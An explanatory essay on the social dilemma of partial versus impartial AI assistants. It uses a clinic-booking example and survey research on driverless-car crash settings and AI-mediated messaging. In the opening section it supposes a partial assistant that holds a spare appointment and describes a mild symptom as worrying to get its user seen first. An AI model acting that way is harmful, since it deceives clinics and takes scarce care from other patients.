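# When people want one rule for everyone's AI and another for their own

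## The dilemma and what would prove it

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans and carries out tasks for the person who gave them. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and anyone else its actions affect is a third party. A partial assistant gives its principal's interests more weight than third parties' interests, while an impartial assistant gives them equal weight.

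People may approve of impartial assistants in general but still want a partial one for themselves. This difference between what a person wants from other people's AI and from their own is called the self-other gap. If many people have it, choosing an AI's values may become a social dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting (here, by using a partial assistant), but everyone does worse if all defect than if no one did.

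### Two patients and one clinic

Suppose Ana and Ben both need a doctor, their clinic has few free appointments this week, and each tells an AI assistant to book one. Assistants already book appointments. Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reports that the American scheduling company Zocdoc opened its booking platform to AI agents in October 2026, after their traffic there had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Appointments are also scarce. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, cites a survey that put the average wait for a nonurgent physical in US cities at 23.5 days. But some health systems may not accept patients' agents. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare thinks health systems must either block these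 agents or build their own.

An impartial assistant would find out what it could about both patients' needs, leave the earliest slot to whoever needed it more, and give back any slot it did not use. A partial assistant would take the earliest slot for its own patient, hold a second as a spare, and perhaps describe a mild symptom as worrying. The table gives each patient's payoff in invented numbers, where higher is better.

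| | Ben's assistant is impartial | Ben's assistant is partial |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant is impartial | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| Ana's assistant is partial | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Ana does not know whether Ben's assistant is impartial or partial. If it is impartial, she gets 3 with an impartial assistant and 4 with a partial one. If it is partial, she gets 1 with an impartial assistant and 2 with a partial one. A partial assistant is therefore better for her either way. Ben reasons the same way, so they both choose partial assistants and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each with impartial ones.

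This fits the standard definition in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review of the psychological research. In a social dilemma, each person gets a higher payoff from defecting no matter what the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

When Ana is asked which single rule should govern everybody's assistant, her own assistant falls under the rule too, so the cells with 4 and 1 drop out and she compares 3 with 2. She chooses impartiality, the opposite of her earlier answer, even though her preferences haven't changed.

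The second condition holds only if partial assistants waste something. If they merely moved good slots from one patient to another, a lone partial assistant might get its principal 4 and leave the other patient 2, while two partial assistants would cancel out and leave both patients at 3. Ana would still want a partial assistant, for the same reasons as before, but there would be no dilemma because nobody would lose when everyone had one. The drop from 3 to 2 in the table stands for waste: spare slots that nobody fills, reports of urgency that the clinic can no longer believe, and staff hours spent checking them.

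Patients could always scramble by telephone. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that assistants could make such problems worse, because they give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them. Ana, for example, might be embarrassed to exaggerate to a receptionist. The paper's example from an existing market is software that buys up tickets in bulk for resale.

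Ana might even gain from an assistant more ruthless than she is. Economists call it strategic delegation when someone gains an advantage by handing a decision to an agent whose goals differ from their own. If everyone knows that Ana would give up her slot to someone in obvious pain, an assistant that would never do so puts her in a stronger position.

### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

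Discussions of the subject often run three claims together:

- People endorse an impartial rule for everyone's assistants.
- The same people want a partial assistant for themselves.
- When everyone has a partial assistant, everyone is worse off than if all assistants were impartial.

Surveys can test the claims about what people endorse and what they want, and the best-known surveys to ask both questions concern driverless cars. The dilemma requires the same people to hold both views. If 70% of a sample endorse the impartial rule and 60% want a partial assistant, as few as 30% may hold both, so researchers have to ask each respondent both questions, or at least report the overlap. A stated wish is also weaker evidence than a purchase or a choice with money at stake.

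No survey can establish the claim about harm, because even if every patient in the country believed that partial assistants would ruin appointment booking, they could be wrong. Testing the claim takes experiments, economic models or field data, and each has a weakness. A model can show under what conditions universal partiality leaves everyone worse off, but not whether a given clinic meets those conditions. In an experiment, people make real choices, but in an artificial setting. Field data come from real markets, where it is hard to find a population of impartial assistants to compare with the partial ones.

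*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure close to the appointment case, which it calls "competitive resource overreach". Several agents share a resource with a fixed capacity, and each requests the amount that is best for itself. Together the requests exceed the capacity, and performance falls below the point of failure, even though a different division would have stayed within capacity and got the work done. In the paper's test, five software agents handling images, text, video, code and voice request computing time from one server. The paper distinguishes overreach from monopolisation, in which a few agents take most of the resource. In overreach, all the agents ask for too much at once, as would happen if every assistant in town held a spare appointment.

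Other results suggest that partiality does not explain every collective failure. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent pursued only its own job, and all received correct evidence that a service with limited capacity had recovered. Agents with the same input responded with the same probabilities, so even when each agent used the evidence better, the group did not necessarily spread its work efficiently over the available capacity. Impartial agents that could not see one another's plans might well fail in the same way. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) traces overload of scarce resources to the diversity of the AI models and to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), neither of which is the same as favouring a principal. It also finds that overload decreases when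 the agents form "tribes".

A common goal doesn't guarantee the good outcome either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes work in which agents shared a cooperative objective, but private communication could still lead them into conflicting goals and worse joint performance. The 3 in the table's first cell is therefore an assumption that needs its own test. A convincing experiment would keep the agents, the capacity and the information fixed, vary only the weight each agent gives to third parties, and measure all four cells.

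The remedy that makes sense depends on which of the three claims hold. A mandate is a legal rule that fixes how an AI must behave, whatever its user wants. If universal partiality does no general harm, a mandate for impartial assistants takes away something people want without benefiting them. If people do not want partial assistants, a mandate is unnecessary, and an impartial default (the behaviour an AI shows unless its user changes the setting) would probably be enough. If people reject the impartial rule, a mandate may still prevent harm, but it will have little public support. People have reason to want a law that binds them only when all three claims hold.

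### Direct and social alignment

Economists have terms for the conflict between Ana's wishes and everyone's. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two ways an AI system can be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals it should. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

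They illustrate the difference with a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on anyway, the failure is in social alignment, since the system does exactly what he wants. Ana's partial assistant is like the second case, so better engineering would not help Ben and could hurt him.

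An "operator" in their sense creates, runs and controls the system. A company creates a consumer assistant, while Ana only gives it instructions, so "operator" only loosely matches "principal". Gabriel and colleagues therefore count four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their view, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, or society at the user's expense. This test depends on what counts as disproportionate, which they leave to principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation.

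Korinek and Balwit say the gap between direct and social alignment consists of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. In the table, whichever assistant Ben has, Ana gains 1 by switching from an impartial assistant to a partial one, and Ben loses 2. Ben's loss is the externality, and Ana has no reason to count it when she chooses.

Ana's incentive to switch depends on how much she cares about Ben. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfectly altruistic operator, who counts other people's welfare as much as their own, would close the gap. Let *w* be the weight Ana puts on Ben's payoff relative to hers, so that *w* = 0 is pure selfishness and *w* = 1 is perfect altruism. With the payoffs here, switching to a partial assistant is worth 1 − 2*w* to her, which is negative if she cares about Ben more than half as much as she cares about herself. The dilemma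 could disappear if people care that much about strangers at the same clinic, but whether they do is an empirical question.

Society's goals are harder to define than Ana's. We could add up everyone's payoffs, which gives 6 when both assistants are impartial, 5 when one is partial and 4 when both are. Or we could consider only the worst-off person, who gets 3 when both are impartial, 1 when one is partial and 2 when both are. Both methods rank universal impartiality first, but one partial assistant is better than two by the first method and worse by the second. Korinek and Balwit doubt that a society can ever rank all its options, and ask only that AI systems respect the rankings that people broadly agree on.

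They also make an exception for competition. Society lets competing companies harm each other, provided they obey the law and consumers benefit. An AI system that helps one company win customers from another can therefore be socially aligned despite the large harm to the loser. So Ben's loss does not by itself show that Ana's assistant has done anything wrong. That depends on whether booking an appointment is the kind of contest in which people may try to win.

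### Three readings of the same answers

Suppose a survey finds that Ana endorses impartial assistants for everyone but wants a partial one herself. The simplest explanation is that she prefers 3 to 2 and 4 to 3 out of self-interest, without making any moral judgment.

A less flattering explanation is hypocrisy. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, psychologists measure it either by whether people do what they judge to be wrong or by whether they judge others more harshly than themselves for the same act. On this reading, Ana believes partial assistants are unfair but exempts her own.

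On another reading, Ana is entirely consistent. People expect a court to be impartial and their lawyer to be on their side, and see no contradiction, because the lawyer works within rules that also bind the other side's lawyer. Ana may likewise want the clinic to allocate slots fairly and her assistant to argue her case. Gabriel and colleagues allow that being an assistant presumably involves some partiality towards the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses a moral basis for this partiality, alongside the duties of loyalty found in law: someone who exercises judgment over interests central to another person's welfare can owe that person a special loyalty, and assistants built for advice or support invite this kind of reliance. At least one developer takes a similar approach. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models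 to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

The lawyer reading is probably the biggest problem for inferring a dilemma from a survey. If it is right, the gap may come from the wording, because respondents heard a question about fair rules, then one about loyal agents, and answered both sensibly.

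One way to tell the readings apart is to ask Ana about Ben's assistant. If she thinks like a lawyer's client, she will accept that it favours Ben, and she will condemn tactics such as lying about symptoms whether his assistant or hers uses them. If she is a hypocrite, she will blame his assistant for what she excuses in her own. If she is merely self-interested, she will wish his assistant were impartial but will have no reason to call it wrong for favouring Ben.

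Researchers can also vary what Ana stands to gain. Behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose a rule without knowing which position they will hold under it, they can choose the same rule out of self-interest or fairness. To distinguish these motives, researchers can then tell Ana that she will have a much better assistant than Ben, so that she would come out ahead if every assistant were partial. Her support for the impartial rule should fall away if self-interest explains her answers, but survive if she holds a settled view about fair rules.

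Another test is whether people choose differently in private. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* recounts that people behave more morally in public than in private, so a hypocrite should choose a partial assistant more often when nobody can see the choice, while someone who thinks partiality is legitimate has nothing to hide. The test is limited because a self-interested person with a reputation to protect would also wait for privacy, and some hypocrites deceive themselves as well as their audience.

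*Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* describes the classic experiments in which participants flip a coin in private to decide who gets a pleasant task and who gets a dull one. Some misreport the result in their own favour, so they look fair and still get the better task. People could use an impartial assistant in the same way. Ana could select the fair setting, tell the assistant that her sore throat is agony, and let it work out impartially that she should go first. In a survey, she would count as a supporter of impartial AI. To detect the exaggeration, someone would have to compare what patients told their assistants with what the doctor found.

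## Surveys about driverless cars

Engineers have to decide in advance how a driverless car will behave in a crash. Suppose pedestrians step into the road too late for the car to brake, and it can miss them only by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger. The passenger is the car's principal, and the pedestrians are third parties. A casualty-minimising car does whatever kills the fewest people, so it counts every life equally, like an impartial assistant. A self-protective car saves its passenger whatever the harm to others, which is an extreme form of partiality.

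Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported six online surveys about which driverless cars people approve of and which they would buy. They questioned 1,928 US residents between June and November 2015, recruiting them for 25 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. *Science* published the paper in 2016. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces the published figures with annotations, and they match those in the manuscript.

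### Six American surveys

In Study 1, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%). They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), with a median answer of 85. Fewer participants, 67%, expected cars to actually work that way.

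Support for sacrificing the passenger depends heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. In Study 2, 451 people saw versions of the dilemma with 1 to 100 pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians, was already strong at five, and eventually reached about the same level as in Study 1.

The first sign of a self-other gap came in Study 3, where 259 people imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Even with a family member in the car, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers to minimise casualties above the midpoint of a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this to them and their relative was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a self-protective one. However, this compares what people call moral with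 what they would buy, and someone can call an act moral without wanting strangers' cars to perform it.

In Study 4, 267 participants each divided 100 points among several crash algorithms, first by how moral each one was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and then by how likely they were to buy a car that had it. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own car.

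That 17-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's text reports a significance test, but the test compares the 33 points with what participants gave, as buyers, to a different algorithm, which swerves into one pedestrian to save ten, and not with the 50 points for other people's cars. The 33 may also reflect indifference. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the paper, describe the options as a casualty-minimising algorithm, a self-protective one and one that picks at random. Someone who was indifferent among the three would give each about 33 points. If the description is right, the typical participant was less enthusiastic about the impartial car when buying one, but did not reject it. Medians also can't show how many individuals wanted the impartial car for others and a partial one for themselves.

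The last two surveys were about the law. In Study 5, 376 people considered a human driver or an algorithm that could save 1 or 10 pedestrians by sacrificing the person in the car. They rated the sacrifice as moral in both cases (median 70). They were more willing to see the law enforce it for algorithms than for human drivers, but average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint in every version. Agreement was highest for an algorithm that saved 10 lives, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

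In Study 6, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car with and without a government requirement that such cars minimise casualties. The median rating was 21 with the requirement and 59 without it. Even participants who imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians gave government regulation lukewarm support, with a confidence interval of 36 to 48. Bonnefon and his co-authors inferred that a mandate might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

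They called the overall pattern the "classic signature of a social dilemma", but the answers about the law don't fit that description very well. In the appointment example, Ana would vote for a rule that bound everyone. Under the theory of social dilemmas, self-interested participants who saw driverless cars the same way should have welcomed a mandate, but on average participants didn't. Perhaps they distrusted government, or perhaps they thought only of a crash in which they were the passenger and forgot that the rule would also protect them when they were on foot.

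### Results from Japan, Britain and China

Researchers have often asked how driverless cars should behave in a crash but seldom which car people would buy. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, list thirteen earlier studies of public opinion on crash dilemmas, one of which collected about 40 million decisions. Only two of the thirteen, the American surveys and a Chinese one, measured purchase preferences.

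The largest replication, which is not on that list, is Morita and Managi's *Causes of Social Dilemma*. They asked people across Japan the questions from Study 3 and analysed 14,829 responses from those with at least some intention of buying a driverless car. Takaguchi and colleagues instead asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan to choose among four options: a car that always saves the most people, one that always saves the occupants, one that always saves the pedestrians, and a random choice. The table shows what people in each survey wanted for themselves.

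| Sample | Casualty-minimising car | Self-protective car | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 259 people | 19 | 50 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100, with a family member riding |
| Japan, 14,829 people | 38.8 | 41.9 | Mean likelihood of buying, out of 100 |
| UK, 186 people | 45.7% | 23.4% | Share choosing this car |
| Japan, 346 people | 24.6% | 15.6% | Share choosing this car |

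The American result looks like an outlier. Some of its contrast with the large Japanese survey comes from comparing American medians with Japanese means, and the American medians are from the version with a relative in the car. Still, a difference of 3 points on a 100-point scale is small, and in the two samples where people chose among settings, more people chose the casualty-minimising car than the self-protective one.

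Morita and Managi's data also come close to showing the overlap that Study 4 left out. Among people who judged swerving to be the more moral action and preferred one car over the other, most (3,952) were more likely to buy the car that would swerve. The other 2,489, about 17% of all respondents, were more likely to buy the self-protective car, despite their moral view. Morita and Managi nevertheless conclude that the social dilemma will occur in Japan, since slightly more people preferred the self-protective car (36.7%) than the casualty-minimising one (32.3%).

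Takaguchi and colleagues asked participants which setting they would choose for their own driverless car and which single setting all driverless cars should have, reminding them that they might be occupants or pedestrians. In the UK, 55.3% picked "save the most" as the rule for everyone, but only 45.7% picked it for their own car. In Japan, the most popular choice was "save the pedestrians", which 54.6% picked as the rule and 56.9% picked for their own car. This setting favours third parties over the principal, so it isn't impartial, and the Japanese participants were at least as willing to accept it for themselves as to impose it on others.

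Results were similar when the same participants made 36 choices between cars with different settings and prices, which the researchers used to estimate what each setting was worth to them. For the average British participant, moving from "save the most" to "save the occupants" was as unwelcome as a price rise of about £3,170. If the American pattern had held in Britain, people would have been willing to pay extra for protection. However, 65 of the 186 participants did prefer the car that saved its occupants, so a market that offered both cars could put many self-protective cars on the road even if the average buyer wanted something else.

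In China the preference for the self-protective car was clearer, but the moral disapproval was missing. Liu found in *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles* that 580 participants had a stronger intention to use the self-protective car and saw more benefit in it, but judged the two cars' decisions to be equally right. They wanted a car that favored them without endorsing an impartial rule, so they are more like the client who sees nothing wrong with having a loyal lawyer than like a hypocrite.

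Willingness to pay for any driverless car may matter more than the choice of crash setting. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, again found that people in Japan tended not to want the "moral" car. They also found that consumers there would not pay enough for any kind of autonomous driving to gain a meaningful share of the car market.

### How role and wording change the answers

When Takaguchi and colleagues told participants to imagine that a young family member would often ride in the car, the share choosing "save the occupants" rose from 23.4% to 57% in the UK and from 15.6% to 40.2% in Japan. Some of the apparent selfishness in these surveys may therefore be loyalty to a child, which many people regard as a duty.

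The researchers also tested the reverse case, a young relative who would often be a pedestrian, and the share choosing "save the pedestrians" rose to 50% in the UK and 74.3% in Japan. This makes little sense as a purchase, because a car that spares pedestrians protects the relative only from the buyer's own car, and almost all the danger on the street comes from other people's cars. Many participants probably treated the question about their own purchase as a vote on how cars in general should behave. If so, the answers don't cleanly separate what people want for themselves from what they want for everyone, and the gap between the two could be larger than the surveys suggest.

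Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested how people's roles affect their judgments. In four online experiments in Germany with 1,390 people in total, they randomly assigned each person to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Participants had 15 seconds to say whom the car should sacrifice. Two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against one, two, five or ten passengers.

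People who took the passenger's role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the pedestrian's role were always the most willing. The difference remained even at ten lives to one. Still, most "passengers" would sacrifice themselves for a group of pedestrians, and most "pedestrians" would sacrifice themselves for a carful of passengers. With one life on each side, observers mostly chose to sacrifice the passenger, whereas only 23% of Americans in Study 2 had approved of doing so. People in some places evidently don't assume that a car should protect its passenger by default.

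Each German participant judged from only one position, so these experiments can't measure a gap within any individual. But because participants were randomly assigned to positions, the experiments do show that self-interest affects moral judgments as well as purchases. Participants were asked how the car should act, the same kind of question Bonnefon and colleagues used to find out which rule people endorse. Americans who endorsed sacrifice from a detached position might therefore have endorsed it less firmly if they had first pictured themselves in the passenger seat.

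Mayer and colleagues also checked whether people only pretended to be willing to die for others. In a fifth experiment, with 1,380 people, everyone took the role of a lone pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. One group answered directly whether the car should kill the five to save them, and 41.0% said yes. The others answered through a method that hides individual opinions. They read the same statement next to "I was born in November or December" and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or else with both or neither. (Some saw the remaining ten months instead, as a check that people had followed the instructions.)

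No one can tell from such an answer what a given person thinks, but the group's opinion can be estimated because, according to official statistics, 15.8% of birthdays fall in November or December. If π is the share who want the car to save them, the share answering "both or neither" should be 0.158π + 0.842(1 − π). Solving for π gave 40.1%, almost the same as the result from the direct question.

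The indirect method can detect when embarrassment changes people's answers. In an earlier study of hand-washing during the pandemic, 94.5% claimed good habits when researchers asked directly, but only 78.1% did when asked indirectly. So the 60% who said they would let the car kill them to save five people were probably not saying so to look good. This is evidence against hypocrisy meant to impress others, but not against self-deception.

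In their commentary, Martin and colleagues attributed the American result to the way the questions described the crash. Participants in several of the studies pictured themselves only as passengers, and might have forgotten that everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. They also objected that Bonnefon and colleagues had not asked how willing people were to have others buy each car. This objection is only partly fair, because Study 4 included a question about how comfortable participants were with the algorithms in other people's cars.

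Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, then tested the first complaint in three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the sole passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. In the first two experiments, each person then divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve to minimise casualties and a car that would stay on course to protect its passenger. In the first, those who saw only the passenger's side spent £10,040 more on the car that would stay on course, while those who saw both sides spent £30,027 more on the car that would swerve. The second experiment used slightly different wording and found differences of £5,973 and £28,360 in the same directions. In the third, people's willingness to buy and ride in each car reversed in the same way.

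A single change in the story moved the average answer by about £40,000, on a scale from £50,000 in favour of one car to £50,000 in favour of the other. Stated preferences that shift this easily are a poor basis for predicting a market.

But the experiments don't remove the dilemma, although Martin and colleagues suggest they do. Telling people that they might be on either side of the crash puts them behind a veil of ignorance, where the theory already predicts that they will choose the impartial rule. A real buyer is not behind that veil, because she knows that when her own car has to choose, she will almost always be inside it. She will be a pedestrian too, but then other people's cars will endanger her, and she can't change their settings by changing her own. The passenger-only version of the question, which Martin and colleagues consider incomplete, therefore describes her position more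 accurately.

The experiments also do not show why people choose the impartial car behind the veil. Martin and colleagues say that self-interest favoured neither car because participants had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but the scenario gave no odds. A participant who thought she was equally likely to be any of the eleven people involved would have had a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car stayed on course and a 1 in 11 chance if it swerved, so self-interest would have favoured the impartial car.

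The same arithmetic shows who would gain if all cars minimised casualties. Let *p* be the chance that a person caught up in such a crash is the passenger. She dies with probability *p* if every car minimises casualties and with probability 1 − *p* if every car protects its passenger, so she gains from the impartial rule only if *p* is below one half. For the average person in a crash with one passenger and ten pedestrians, *p* is 1/11. For someone who hardly ever walks, *p* might be above one half, in which case she would lose from the rule. So although universal partiality would kill more people overall, driverless cars may not strictly satisfy the requirement that it leave everyone worse off.

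### Uncertain injuries, rare crashes and imaginary purchases

In the scenarios used in all these surveys, somebody is certain to die. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and said that public discussion would have to consider expected risks. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) replaced certain death with a chance of serious injury. American participants programmed a simulated car to hit either a wall or five pedestrians. Three other drivers supposedly did the same, but a computer script made their choices.

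Most participants chose the wall, but their choices depended on the risks. In one experiment with 276 people, the researchers set the driver's risk and the pedestrians' risk separately at 10%, 50% or 90%. People chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was lower or the pedestrians' risk was higher. In another, 111 people could set the level of pedestrian risk above which their car should switch to the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it, so on average participants would accept a larger risk for themselves to spare five people a smaller one.

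This gives a rough idea of how much weight drivers put on strangers. If the driver's risk is *d*, each pedestrian's risk is *q*, and *w* is again the weight she puts on a stranger, she should choose the wall when 5*wq* is greater than *d*, so her threshold for *q* is *d*/(5*w*). An impartial driver (*w* = 1) who faces a 50% risk would choose the wall once the pedestrians' risk passed 10%. A threshold just under the driver's own risk implies a weight just over one fifth. If the average driver in the experiment reasoned this way, she gave strangers at least that much weight, but she could still have favored herself considerably.

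In the last experiment, de Melo and colleagues told some of the 200 participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, at least when the pedestrians' risk was high, and told others that few had. Participants were more likely to choose the wall if they believed most others did, but many chose it even when they thought few others would. They behaved more like people who will do their share if others do theirs than like selfish people in a social dilemma, who would ignore others' choices. However, nobody was in danger, and the participants gave up nothing by being generous.

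Bonnefon and colleagues gave several reasons why these crashes matter even though most owners will never face one. With millions of driverless cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen to someone. The software must contain some rule for them even if they never happen. Such crashes are also vivid, so they may influence buyers and the public more than their frequency deserves.

The first two answers explain why society needs a rule, but not why a buyer would care about it. Rarity shrinks the benefit to the passenger and the harm to pedestrians in the same proportion, so the conflict of interest remains. But it also gives the buyer less reason to pay for a self-protective setting, or even to look for it in a menu. Only the third answer gives buyers a strong motive, and it is a prediction about how people will react to news of real crashes.

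Bonnefon and his colleagues suggested in 2017 that manufacturers could ease the dilemma by stressing how much driverless cars reduce a passenger's overall risk. Morita and Managi's survey in Japan offers some indirect evidence on this. People who expected driverless cars to prevent more accidents thought swerving more moral but leaned further towards buying the self-protective car. In the statistical model, that car's lead was about 14 points among people who expected far fewer accidents and close to zero among those who expected far more. This correlation can't show what an advertising campaign would do, but it doesn't support the idea that confidence in the technology makes people more willing to buy an impartial car.

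Finally, the purchases were imaginary, since participants in 2015 could not buy a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the large difference in Study 6 reflected opinion at the very start of a new public issue and might not last. Takaguchi and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about that difference. Before their survey mentioned crash settings, British participants rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at an average of 5.13 on a seven-point scale. The average fell to 4.14 when they imagined that every car had to save the most people, and to 4.13 when they imagined that every car had to save its occupants. Fear of being sacrificed can't explain the fall under the occupant-saving rule. People may dislike having no choice of setting, or may lose interest in a car after being told how it might kill them. Sales of heavier cars, which protect their occupants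 partly at the expense of people outside, are better evidence of what buyers will pay for.

Crash dilemmas are also an unusual kind of conflict between a principal and third parties. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues note that research on the ethics of driving has concentrated on life-and-death choices and neglected low-stakes decisions in ordinary traffic. The decisions Ana delegates to her assistant are more like merging into a queue of cars than choosing whom to kill. She might be more generous than a car buyer, because she loses so little by giving up an early appointment. But she also faces the choice every time she books and can see what she has given up, whereas the owner of an impartial car will probably never find out what they have given up.

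## Surveys about assistants and other AI software

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have asked people all three car questions about AI assistants: which kind is more moral, which kind other people should have, and which kind they would choose for themselves. Researchers have asked some of these questions about assistants and others about simpler software. The evidence on Ana's case is therefore indirect, and some of it is very different from the American car results.

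*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts the questions of Bonnefon and colleagues to language models, the programs behind today's assistants, instead of to people. When the scenario made an unmodified model the passenger, the model predicted that the car would protect its passenger in 11% of cases, compared with 49% when the passenger was someone else. These figures measure the model's output and don't show what its users want.

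### One dataset with two rankings

The closest existing data come from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company, which makes ChatGPT, had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions on contested subjects. According to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which reuses the data, participants ranked the answers twice, once by personal preference and once by what they thought would be best for the world overall.

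These only resemble the two halves of a self-other gap, because choosing the best answer for the world is not the same as choosing an assistant that gives everyone equal weight, and many of the questions involve no third party whose interests conflict with the user's. One example in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

Another of their examples does contain such a conflict. A manager who believes that women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria for a good reply that participants rated highly included warning the manager about the legal risks, challenging the stereotype and not encouraging job advertisements for men only. Participants evidently did not want an assistant to serve the manager regardless of the harm to women who applied. But they were judging a stranger's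 request, and nobody asked what they would want from their own assistant if they were hiring.

Nobody seems to have compared the two rankings, either. OpenAI compared participants' preferences with the rules it publishes for its models' behaviour, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. It cautioned that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences, which did not necessarily consider broader social factors. Hitzig and colleagues concentrated on the criteria, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* uses the rankings to simulate elections. Since OpenAI has released the data, a researcher could count how many people changed their ranking when they thought about the world, and check whether they ranked the answers that most favoured the user lower.

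Other research on what people want from assistants covers only their own assistants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instructed the 3,603 people who rated answers to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found that 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions. However, an assistant can agree with Ana about politics and still let Ben have the early appointment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) is slightly more relevant, because some of its tasks affect other people and participants can reject every AI adviser offered, but they still choose an adviser only for themselves.

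### Expecting worse of other people

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, asked about both sides. They studied software that changes a message before it reaches the other person, for example by rewriting an email or altering the speaker's facial expression on a video call. Using such a tool is a mild form of partiality, because it benefits the sender and harms the recipient if it misleads them.

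In Study 1, conducted in August 2021, a representative sample of 477 people in the UK rated six examples on five-point scales. They rated secret use less acceptable than open use (2.72 against 3.41) and thought other people were more likely than themselves to use the tools (3.73 against 2.80). In Study 2, a year later, a representative sample of 765 Americans answered questions about either their own use or other people's.

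| Study 2 | Own use | Other people's use |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable, from 0 to 100 | 52.85 | 57.64 |
| How likely, from 0 to 100 | 40.44 | 71.41 |
| Rise in expected use for each extra point of acceptability | 0.78 | 0.34 |

People rated others' use of the tools as slightly more acceptable than their own, and expected to use the tools much less than others would. If attitudes had followed the car pattern, people would have objected to other people's tools and wanted their own. The difference in acceptability is small, and one caption in the published paper says there was none, but the test in the text found one (p = 0.007). Its direction is the opposite of hypocrisy, in the sense of judging others more harshly than oneself.

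The table's last row shows how closely expected use follows acceptability. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, an earlier version of the paper, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) took the weaker link for other people to mean that participants expected others to use the tools less responsibly. That interpretation may go too far. Ana knows that she will follow her own standards and that strangers will follow theirs, so she would see a weaker link between her standards and their behaviour even if she thought them perfectly conscientious.

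The expectations in the second row can't both be right. In a representative sample, "other people" are on average much like the participants, so the two figures should roughly match. The earlier version of the paper concluded that people overestimate others' use, but participants may instead have underestimated their own. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a later American survey, makes this more plausible because it found that people underestimate how widely others use chatbots to write messages. If people are poor at predicting their own use of a tool that gives them an advantage, surveys will understate the demand for partial assistants.

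Whom participants had in mind also matters. In *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, Setionago (2026) points out that Purcell and colleagues did not specify whether "others" meant friends, colleagues or strangers. Setionago also notes that their data predate many current tools. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, participants thought people close to them were less likely than the general population to use chatbots for messages.

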